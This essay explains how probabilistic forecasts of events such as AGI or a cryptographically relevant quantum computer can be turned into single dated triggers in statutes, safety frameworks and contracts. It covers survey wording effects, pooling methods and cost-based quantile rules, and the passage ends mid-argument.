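# Turning probabilistic timing forecasts into single dated triggers in law, safety frameworks and contracts

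## Timing forecasts and dated triggers

A timing forecast is an estimate of when an uncertain event will happen. Forecasters make such estimates especially for new technologies. They might estimate the year in which AI systems will match human professionals, or the year in which someone will build a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), a machine able to break the public-key encryption in wide use. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. People who write statutes, contracts and company safety frameworks face the same uncertainty, but they usually have to choose one calendar date because a firm has to know when its duties begin. One forecast can support several defensible dates, and each date leaves out some of the information in the forecast.

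In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI would count as having arrived once most of the panel agreed that it had. In the resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the same experts put the chance of its coming by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%, so the middle half of the forecast spans 26 years.

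Two months after the survey closed, EU legislators adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act. Under it, the main duties for high-risk AI systems begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for another. The legislators had to deal with uncertainty about when firms would have the technical standards they need in order to comply, which were running late, rather than about when AGI would arrive. A drafter who wanted a duty to begin when AGI arrives would have to convert 26 years into a single date like these.

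### The shape of a timing forecast

A timing distribution is a forecast that gives, for every date t, the probability F(t) that the event will have happened by then. F(t) can only rise or stay level as t gets later. It need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may leave some probability on "never". Analysts often draw F(t) as a rising curve. For example, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* represents researchers' survey answers as curves and compares the dates when they pass 20%, 50% and 80%.

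The three AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so putting them on such a curve means multiplying their probabilities by the 80% chance that it does. This gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with 20% left for dates after 2100 and for never. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. On these figures, F(t) passes 50% after 2050 but before 2065, around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between those dates.

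Three more terms describe the same curve from other sides. A quantile is the date by which the event has happened with a stated probability, and the median is the 50% quantile. The survival function, 1 − F(t), gives the probability that the event has still not happened at t. The hazard rate is the probability per year that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For a whole calendar year:

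hazard rate in a year = (F at the end of the year − F at its start) ÷ (1 − F at its start)

All worked examples from here on use one invented forecast, the example distribution, made on 1 January 2027. It can represent the timing of any one-time event, such as the arrival of the first CRQC. Within each period, the probability is spread evenly across the years.

| Period | Probability in the period | Probability per year | F(t) at the end | 1 − F(t) at the end | Hazard rate, first and last year |
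| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 90% | 5.0%, 5.3% |
| 2029–2030 | 15% | 7.5% | 25% | 75% | 8.3%, 9.1% |
| 2031–2034 | 25% | 6.25% | 50% | 50% | 8.3%, 11.1% |
| 2035–2040 | 20% | 3.3% | 70% | 30% | 6.7%, 10.0% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% | 1% | 80% | 20% | 3.3%, 4.8% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | | | | |

The survival column is needed to update the forecast as time passes. Suppose the event has not happened by the end of 2030, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The forecaster drops the 25% assigned to 2027–2030 and rescales the remaining 75% to 100%. The chance of the event by the end of 2034 falls from 50% to 33% (25 ÷ 75), and the median moves from the end of 2034 to the autumn of 2038. If a legislature had taken a date from the original median, that date would still be 31 December 2034.

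### One forecast, several dates

Someone who asks this forecaster for "the date" can get quite different answers, all of them correct. The likeliest single years are 2029 and 2030, at 7.5% each, even though the chance that the event comes after 2030 or never is 75%. The median is end-2034. The year with the highest hazard rate is 2034: anyone still waiting on 1 January 2034 faces an 11.1% chance in the next twelve months, more than in any earlier year. (The sharp drop to 6.7% in 2035 is an artefact of spreading the probability evenly within periods.)

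The example distribution has no mean, because an average needs a date for every outcome and "never" has none. Leaving out the last 20% gives a mean of about September 2034, but only for cases where the event happens by 2050. Assigning the last 20% to the end of 2100 gives a mean of late 2047, and assigning it to the end of 2200 gives late 2067, although the forecaster's opinion is the same. Quantiles are more robust. The median stays at the end of 2034 whatever date after 2050 is assigned to the last 20%. But some quantiles have no date either, including the 90% quantile in this example.

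Which quantile a rule should use depends on the consequences of acting too early and of acting too late. Any date in a rule implies a risk tolerance, even if the drafter picked the date because it was a round number. That tolerance is the probability, under a given forecast, that the event comes before the date. Under the example distribution, a drafter who chooses the end of 2028 accepts a 10% risk that the event comes first, and one who chooses the end of 2040 accepts a 70% risk.

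### Calibration

All of this assumes that the probabilities deserve some trust. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30%, about 30% happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If a hundred independent events each have a 25% probability, about 25 should happen, and fewer than 16 or more than 34 would be surprising.

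The first cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) will arrive only once, and a single event is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2030 and another gives it 50%. If it happens by then, the outcome favours the second forecaster by a factor of two, and if it doesn't, the outcome favours the first by 75 to 50, a factor of one and a half. Someone who began with no view about which forecaster was better would end up only mildly inclined towards one.

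The best available substitute is to check the same people's forecasts on nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about a benchmark from the organisation METR that measures how long a software task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The panel forecast the longest task length at which a model would reach 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

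That is some evidence that the panel underestimated progress, but only weak evidence about a median of 2050 for AGI, because a forecaster can underestimate progress on software tasks this year and still be right about every occupation in 25 years. Forecasts about the same technology also tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent forecasts would.

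### What the dates in rules do

A dated trigger is a calendar date on which a legal or contractual consequence takes effect without further decision. An event trigger is a rule whose consequence takes effect when someone finds that a defined event has occurred, and a probability trigger is a rule whose consequence takes effect when a forecast probability crosses a stated level. Event and probability triggers tend to include calendar dates too. Dates serve different purposes in rules, and what counts as "too early" or "too late" depends on the purpose.

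| Kind of date | What happens on it | If it is too early | If it is too late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a duty | A new obligation begins to bind | Firms pay before the danger, or the means of complying, exists | People go unprotected in the meantime |
| Compliance deadline | Existing systems must meet the rule | Those bound cannot finish in time | Old systems stay in use |
| Expiry (sunset) | A power, duty or right ends | It ends while the reason for it persists | It outlives its reason |
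| Review date | Someone must look at the rule again | There is little new to learn | The event may already have come |
| Long-stop date | The consequence follows even though nobody has found the triggering event | The event trigger hardly gets a chance to operate | The duty stays suspended for as long as nobody makes the finding |
| Contractual milestone | A delivery, a payment or a change of rights falls due | The party that must perform bears the loss | The party that is waiting bears it |

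The amended AI Act has examples of most of these. On 2 December 2027, a duty starts for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed it by sixteen months because the standards and the national authorities were not ready, and they argued in the recitals that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

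Compliance deadlines apply to those who were already active when the rule arrived. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's marking duty. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. The gap reflects lead time, which is how long those bound by a rule need to comply once they start. For example, if replacing a system takes four years and a drafter wants the work done by end-2030, when the example distribution stands at 25%, the work has to begin on the day the forecaster publishes.

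Under the European Union text, the European Commission receives certain powers to adopt secondary rules for five years from 27 July 2026. It must report on them at least nine months before the period ends, so by late October 2030. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. A sunset clause that renews by default is much more likely to end powers too late than too early. If the powers concerned an event whose timing followed the example distribution, there would be about a 24% chance that it had happened by the time of the report.

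A long-stop date is the date on which a consequence takes effect even if nobody has yet found that its triggering event has happened. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 regulation, included such dates. The high-risk duties were to start after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on fixed dates at the latest. Contracts can pair events and dates in the same way. If a licence has only a fixed end date, at the end of 2034, the example distribution gives the licensee a 50% chance of still holding it when the forecast event happens.

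### Forecasts, targets, deadlines and scenarios

The phrase "by the end of 2034" can appear in a forecast, a target, a legal deadline or a scenario. A forecaster gives a probability that the event will happen by then and should revise it when evidence arrives. A company that sets a target announces what it will try to bring about. A legislator who sets a deadline, which may be well or badly chosen but isn't true or false, creates a duty that binds whether or not the event ever happens. A scenario writer assumes the date to work out what would follow.

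Business textbooks have long warned against confusing forecasts with goals. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, defines goals as "what you would like to have happen" and criticizes managers for often setting them without forecasting whether they are realistic.

OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher is a target that people read as a forecast. Chief executive Sam Altman said in a livestream in October 2025 that the company was aiming for an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. He said the company might fail completely, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). But his wording was mixed. He also called the timetable plausible, as a forecaster might, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says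 it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, and a journalist at The Information heard a "very specific prediction" from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A target date has no probability attached, so March 2028 could be the 20% or the 80% quantile of what OpenAI's researchers privately expect. The company can also decide to miss the target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) commits the company to slowing or stopping development where it cannot make a system safe enough, and describes a two-week pause in part of its training that summer.

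In the same post, dated 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal on time. This should slightly raise confidence in the 2028 date, but it is a single event, and OpenAI judged it by its own measurements. Those measurements also show that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Scenarios cause a different confusion, because a vivid story with a year in its title looks like a prediction of that year. *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, based its timeline on Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that this median had moved somewhat later by publication, and that the team considered the scenario's year close to the likeliest one. An event can still be unlikely to happen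 by its likeliest year. In the example distribution, no year is likelier than 2029, but the chance that the event comes after 2029 or never is 82.5%. Several newspapers later compared the scenario's likeliest year with the team's newer medians, one of the errors that prompted the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

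## How several forecasts become one distribution

The newspapers compared the scenario's most likely year with later medians, but these are different points on a distribution. Whole distributions can also differ, for reasons that are harder to spot. To produce a timing distribution, someone has to define the event, set the forecast's assumptions, word the question, choose the respondents and combine their answers. Each of these choices can move the median by years, and in surveys about advanced AI a change of wording has moved it by more than half a century.

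### What counts as the event

Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions, runs two similar questions about general AI. On 26 July 2026 its list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The four-year gap comes from the questions' different definitions. There was a similar gap in February 2025, when Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed October 2027 for the weaker system and July 2032 for the stronger one.

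The stronger system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send it images and audio as well as text. A drafter who saw only the words "general AI" could easily use the wrong distribution. In the February 2025 forecast, the weaker system had a 75% chance of arriving by March 2032, while the stronger one had only a 50% chance of arriving by July 2032.

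Forecasts that use the same criteria can still give different dates. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a small market called *When will the first general AI system be devised* that uses Metaculus's criteria for the stronger system and has shown an expected year of 2036. Its bettors are a different crowd from Metaculus's forecasters, and its figure is a mean, which a few bets on very late years can make much later.

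AI being able to do a job and employers using it for that job are also separate events. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that level. Adding the two medians gives 2044, but the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. Both forecasts have long tails of late dates, so if the two waits are independent, the median for use is probably later than 2044. A rule on safety testing depends on when such AI exists, while a fund for displaced workers depends on when employers use it.

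Some definitions are so loose that experts disagree about whether the event has already happened. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it unachievable. The sample is small, but the split would be a serious problem for a statute whose duties began when "AGI" existed and which didn't define the word more strictly, because more than a fifth of these researchers would consider those duties already in force.

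*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when one of the project's main milestones, the "Automated Coder", will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone is much narrower than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could have an Automated Coder years before anyone has AGI in the Institute's sense, so the two forecasts can give different dates even if the forecasters agree.

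### What the forecast takes for granted

The Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the median is around 2057 on the rough calculation above, so quoting 2050 without the condition moves the forecast about seven years earlier.

That calculation multiplied the medians of two questions to reach a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. An invented example shows how far off this method can be. Two panels of three experts agree on the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and each panel's median chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 at all, is 50%. The panels differ only in which expert gave which answer.

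| Expert | AGI before 2100 | Panel X: by 2050, if before 2100 | Panel X: by 2050 | Panel Y: by 2050, if before 2100 | Panel Y: by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 16% | 90% | 72% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels. Multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median gives 25% for panel X and 47.5% for panel Y. The second method is the proper one, but it requires the individual answers. For a reader who has only the published medians, the 40% is a rough figure.

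A forecaster's model can also contain unstated conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow development has to adjust any date that assumes the fastest feasible progress. If a forecast with that assumption gives an event a 50% chance by the end of 2030, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule the event out before then, the unconditional probability is 70% of 50%, or 35%.

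This condition is more complicated for lawmakers, because their own rule might cause the slowdown. They can sensibly use a full-speed forecast to decide how soon to act, since it describes what would happen if nobody intervened. But if they also use it to set the expiry date of a rule that works by slowing things down, the rule could expire before the event, which would then tend to come later than forecast.

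### How the wording changes the answer

The best evidence on wording comes from the surveys that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One part was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

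Grace and colleagues split the respondents at random. They asked half of them how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how high the chance would be within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers describe the same kind of curve, so the two halves should have produced roughly the same one. But the answers given in years put the 50% chance at 17 years, while the answers given as probabilities put it at 34. Because the split was random, a difference of opinion between the groups is very unlikely to explain the gap.

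The raw answers show the same pattern before any curve-fitting. In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski reports that the median respondent in the group that gave years put a 50% chance at 20 years. In the group that gave probabilities, the median answer for 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. Drafters tend to ask "by when?", the wording that produces earlier dates, while risk analysts tend to ask "how likely by then?". Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so a body that commissions its own survey should use both and publish the results separately.

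Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues also asked when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that outperform humans at every task should be able to do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should, if anything, be earlier.

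Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap, but they point out that the questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having such a job in mind may well lead respondents to give a later date, though the survey did not test this.

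*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 50% dates had moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap had shrunk but was still 56 years. About 10% of the researchers invited had replied. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

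A legislator who asks when AI researchers expect machines to match humans could correctly hear 2042, if the forecast is for tasks, or 2098, if it is for occupations. The legislator will probably hear the earlier date. Adamczewski found evidence that the 2023 result for tasks had received far wider coverage than the one for occupations. He recommends combining the two, and his preferred version for 2023 has a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining them stops anyone from choosing whichever result suits them, but it doesn't explain why the answers differ, and neither question produced the date 2073.

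Wording can also change what a percentage means. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on its expert panel, and the post *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that it had asked what share of the panel would later choose a given answer but had presented the replies as ordinary probabilities. These are different quantities, because an expert who is 60% sure that AI will progress quickly may expect nearly everyone on the panel to agree afterwards about whether it did. The Institute's 2026 question on AGI is still partly about agreement, since AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel says so, which could be some time after a system first meets the criteria.

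### Whose answers to use

In spring 2026 the Institute asked three groups when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2028 among superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments), 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the general public. For AGI, under the same condition, the median was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

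People who volunteer for a survey can differ even more from those a researcher selects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited anyone to take a survey, and reported that participants in the previous year's survey had a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. That is twelve years before the AI Impacts researchers' date for all tasks. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, since the researchers' includes physical work, and part probably comes from who reads a blog about AI timelines. The participants' forecasts for 2025 had been about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, so their short timelines are no reason to ignore them. But if a rule-maker used only this group, or only the researchers, that choice would determine much of the answer.

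### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Most survey respondents give only two or three points, so the analyst has to fit a curve to them. Grace and colleagues used a curve with two adjustable parameters, which usually cannot pass through three points. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. Using a more flexible curve makes little difference to the combined result, he found, but the way the analyst combines the curves can make a large one.

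Suppose that on 1 January 2027 two forecasters give their views on the same event. Forecaster A is sure that it will happen within 4 years and thinks every moment in that period equally likely. Forecaster B thinks the same about a period of 40 years. One way to combine them is to pick a date, look up the probability that each gives for that date, and average the probabilities. With t as the number of years from the start of 2027, this gives:

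F(t) = ½ × (t/4 + t/40) for the first 4 years, and ½ × (1 + t/40) after that

The first line reaches 50% at t = 3.64, which is August 2030. The other way is to average the dates on which the forecasters reach a given probability. A reaches probability p after 4p years and B after 40p years, so the average is 22p years. This puts the median at 11 years, or January 2038.

| | A | B | Averaged probabilities | Averaged quantiles |
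| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% quantile | January 2028 | January 2037 | October 2028 | mid-2032 |
| Median | January 2029 | January 2047 | August 2030 | January 2038 |
| 75% quantile | January 2030 | January 2057 | January 2047 | mid-2043 |
| Probability by end-2030 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 18% |

Changing the method moves the median by more than seven years, even though the individual forecasts stay the same. A drafter who will accept a 25% risk that the event comes before the trigger date gets October 2028 from averaging probabilities and mid-2032 from the other method. At the 75% quantile, averaging probabilities gives the later date. Both combined curves have a mean of January 2038, but the standard deviation is 12.2 years when probabilities are averaged and 6.4 years with the other method.

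The case for averaging probabilities is strongest when the forecasters hold rival theories. If A's theory and B's are equally likely to be right, and one of them must be, then by the rules of probability the chance of the event by any date is half of A's figure plus half of B's. Averaging quantiles instead puts 82% of the probability between the start of 2031 and the end of 2048, even though A gives that period no chance and B gives it 45%.

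Averaging quantiles makes more sense when forecasters share the same theory and evidence, and differ only because each misjudges how long the steps will take. Their errors then partly cancel. Averaging probabilities would treat those errors as real uncertainty about the event. In the example, averaging probabilities produces a wider spread than B's own forecast, which is hard to defend if B was already being cautious.

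Researchers' forecasts of automation seem to reflect rival theories rather than noise around a shared estimate. Adamczewski found that one cluster of respondents put the probability of all occupations being automated by 2080 or 2100 near zero, while another put it near 100%. A rule that has to protect people if those who expect early automation are right should therefore start from averaged probabilities, unless there is evidence that the two groups differ only by noise.

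Averaging dates also has a practical weakness, because some people give enormous numbers and others leave some probability on "never". In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for the number of years until full automation of labour reached a 50% chance was about 784,000, while the median was 70. Taking the median of the dates solves this. With an odd number of forecasters, it also gives exactly the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski chose it for this reason, although he says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. On the survey data, the median method gave later dates than averaging probabilities at the early end of the curve and earlier dates at the late end.

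A simple average changes little when a low forecast becomes much lower. If one forecaster gives 10% and another 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second forecaster instead gives 0.1%, a tenth of the earlier probability, the average only falls to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This works well if the extreme forecasters are well informed, but badly if they are overconfident. Adamczewski could not use this method without altering the data, because a single forecast of 0% or 100% determines the result regardless of the others.

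### What a rule should record about its forecast

A rule that relies on a forecast should state the question, the panel, the pooling method and the date, in the text itself or in a published annex. The question has to include its definitions and conditions in full. The date has to be when the panel answered, since forecasts go on changing after a legislature has set its deadline. The AI Impacts results published in September 2026 were already 21 months old. For a rule that relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast, the record might look like this:

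| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Will most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, as the Institute defines it? If so, in which year? |
| Panel | The Institute's AI experts; superforecasters answered separately |
| Pooling method | Median answer to each question; unconditional probabilities come from multiplying the medians |
| Date | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |

The same four entries would also work for expert surveys on quantum computers. The annex should also include the individual answers, without names if necessary. Adamczewski could test other pooling methods on the 2023 survey because he had each respondent's answers, and anyone who wanted to challenge a date in a rule would need individual answers too.

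## How costs pick a date from a distribution

A drafter with a fully documented forecast still has to choose a quantile, and the consequences of being early or late determine which one. If protecting people early imposes little burden but a delay would be disastrous, the date should come from the early part of the distribution.

### The quantile rule

Suppose a rule starts on date d and guards against an event that comes at time T. Each year the rule runs before the event costs a, mostly in compliance work that doesn't protect anyone yet. Each year after the event without the rule costs b, in harm the rule would have prevented. Starting two years early therefore costs 2a, and starting three years late costs 3b.

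To find the best date, the drafter can ask whether it pays to postpone the start by one more day. With probability 1 − F(d), the event hasn't happened by d, and postponing saves a day's worth of a. With probability F(d), it has happened, and postponing adds a day's worth of b. While F(d) is small, postponing pays. As F(d) rises, the expected saving shrinks and the expected cost grows, until they are equal:

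a × (1 − F(d)) = b × F(d), which gives F(d) = a ÷ (a + b)

The best date is therefore a quantile. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the drafter doesn't need either amount in euros. The example distribution gives these dates:

| Cost of a late year compared with an early year | F(d) at the best date | Best date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine times as high (b = 9a) | 10% | end-2028 |
| Three times as high (b = 3a) | 25% | end-2030 |
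| Equal (b = a) | 50% | end-2034 |
| A third as high (a = 3b) | 75% | end-2045 |

The second row is easy to check. During 2030, the probability that the event has already happened averages 21.25%, so postponing the start from end-2029 to end-2030 saves 0.79a and costs 0.64a, which lowers the total expected cost. During 2031 the average is 28.1%, so postponing for another year would save 0.72a but cost 0.84a.

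The example distribution leaves 20% for dates after 2050 and for never. If the event never happens, the rule runs forever without it, so its total cost is unlimited whatever the start date. This doesn't affect the choice of date, because two start dates differ only in the costs that arise between them. Starting at end-2030 instead of end-2029 still saves exactly one year of a if the event never happens. Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs, makes the total finite without moving the best date, because it shrinks any given day's saving and cost by the same factor.

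But the probability of "never" does limit how late the date can be. If a is more than four times b, the formula gives a quantile above 80%, for which the example distribution has no date. If the remaining 20% is all on "never", a later date is always better, so the drafter should set no fixed date.

Some real forecasts are so wide that the cost ratio matters more than the median. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives his distribution for when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Counting from 2026, a rule with b = 9a would start in 2029, one with b = a in 2038, and one with a = 9b around 2126.

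### The same rule in other fields

This result is the solution to the newsvendor problem in operations research. A newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing the day's demand, and unsold copies are worthless. *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) gives the best order as the quantity Q for which F(Q) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co), where F is the distribution of demand, Cu is the cost of ordering one copy too few and Co is the cost of ordering one too many. For a rule, the start date replaces the order and the date of the event replaces demand, so a corresponds to Cu and b to Co. In experiments, people tend to order too close to average demand. Drafters with the same habit would choose dates too close to the middle of the distribution.

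Meteorologists use a simpler version called the cost–loss model. A precaution that has a fixed cost and would prevent a larger loss in bad weather is worth taking when the probability of bad weather is higher than the cost divided by the loss. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Ord thinks it would be irresponsible for the mayor to carry on as if it won't. In the cost–loss model, the town should take any precaution that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent.

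The quantile rule applies the same test every day to the probability that the event has already happened. If the town takes a €20 million precaution and the volcano stays quiet, it has wasted €20 million (a). If it skips the precaution and loses €100 million, it is €80 million (b) worse off than if it had taken the precaution. The threshold is 20%, whether calculated as 20/100 or as a/(a + b) = 20/(20 + 80).

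An extended version of the cost–loss model compares acting now with waiting for the next forecast. On Thursday, the organizer of a Saturday concert might wait for Friday's forecast before deciding whether to cancel. Waiting makes sense if Friday's forecast is likely to be much more accurate and cancelling on Friday costs only a little more. Ord doubts that waiting would work for transformative AI. He expects the uncertainty to last until the event is very close, when only the bluntest responses would still be possible.

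Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a quantile is the best single number when the cost of an error is proportional to its size, with one rate for overestimates and another for underestimates. This remains true if time is stretched or compressed in a way that keeps later dates later, as discounting does.

Gneiting also warns against asking for a single number without saying what it is for. He simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median was less than half the mean. The statistician had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, because forecasting the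 mean minimizes expected squared error. A drafter should ask experts for the date by which they give the event a 25% chance, or whatever quantile the costs require, rather than for "the date".

### Lead time and implied risk tolerance

The quantile rule gives the date by which protection should be in place. To find when work must begin, the drafter subtracts the lead time. If compliance takes six years and b = a, work must begin by end-2028 to meet the end-2034 date. With b = 3a, it should have begun at end-2024, two years before the forecaster published the example distribution. The best remaining choice is to begin at once and finish at end-2032, which raises the risk that the event comes first from 25% to 37.5%. If the work will instead take either four or eight years, with equal probability, the risk is still 37.5%, the average of 25% and 50%.

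The same formula can be used in reverse. From a date's implied risk tolerance, F(d), anyone can calculate the cost ratio that would justify the date:

b ÷ a = (1 − F(d)) ÷ F(d)

Under the example distribution, a legislature that chooses end-2030 implicitly treats being a year late as three times as bad as being a year early (75 ÷ 25), even if no legislator mentioned a ratio. Choosing end-2027 implies that being late is 19 times as bad. Choosing end-2040 implies that being early is 2.3 times as bad as being late, which the sponsors might find hard to defend in public. The same calculation works for any official date, including the 2035 deadline that several governments have set for replacing vulnerable encryption.

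Olivares and his colleagues used this reasoning to study a hospital that reserved operating-room time for heart surgery. Reserving too much time leaves the room idle, and reserving too little makes staff work late. A crude version of their method needs only the share of cases in which the reserved time was enough. If that share were 60%, an hour too much would cost the hospital two-thirds as much as an hour too little. In their full analysis, which adjusts for differences between operations, they found that the hospital gave more weight to the tangible cost of idle rooms than to overruns and long working hours.

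*Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002) examines IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. Economists usually judge such forecasts as if errors in both directions cost the same. Allowing for unequal costs significantly changed whether the forecasts passed tests of rationality. A forecast that looks biased may therefore be a reasonable response to unequal costs, and so may an official date much earlier than the experts' median.

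Inferring a cost ratio from a single date in a statute is much harder. The researchers could compare the times the hospital reserved for many operations with how long those operations took, but a legislature sets one date, which depends on both its forecast and its cost ratio. If the legislators who chose end-2030 privately believed that the event had only a 10% chance of happening by then, their ratio was nine rather than three. They may also have been overconfident, which Olivares and his colleagues consider an important cause of the hospital's overruns. This problem doesn't arise for rules that fix a confidence level and leave the date to be calculated.

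### When the loss comes all at once

Some harms don't grow with each year of delay. A thief who gets into an unprotected archive can copy everything on the first day. Suppose the event causes a single loss *C* if it comes before the rule, however late the rule is. The rule still costs *a* for each year it runs before the event.

Postponing now matters only if the event hasn't happened yet, because otherwise the loss has already occurred. If it hasn't, postponing for a short time saves a at a yearly rate and risks C at the hazard rate. The two balance when:

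hazard rate = a ÷ C

Waiting costs less than acting while the hazard rate is below a ÷ C, and more once it is above. A date that meets the condition therefore minimises cost only if the hazard rate is rising. If the rate is falling, that date is worse than those just before or after it, because a drafter who starts the rule then has gone through the dangerous years without protection and begins paying for it as the danger recedes. If the hazard rate is constant or only ever falls, the drafter should either act at once or wait indefinitely, whichever costs less.

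Take C = 16a, so that a ÷ C is 6.25% a year. In the example distribution, the hazard rate rises from 5.3% in 2028 to 8.3% in 2029, so end-2028 is a minimum. At the end of 2040 it drops from 10.0% to 3.3%, which makes that date a local maximum. To find out whether end-2028 is also better than never starting the rule, the drafter has to say what happens to the last 20%:

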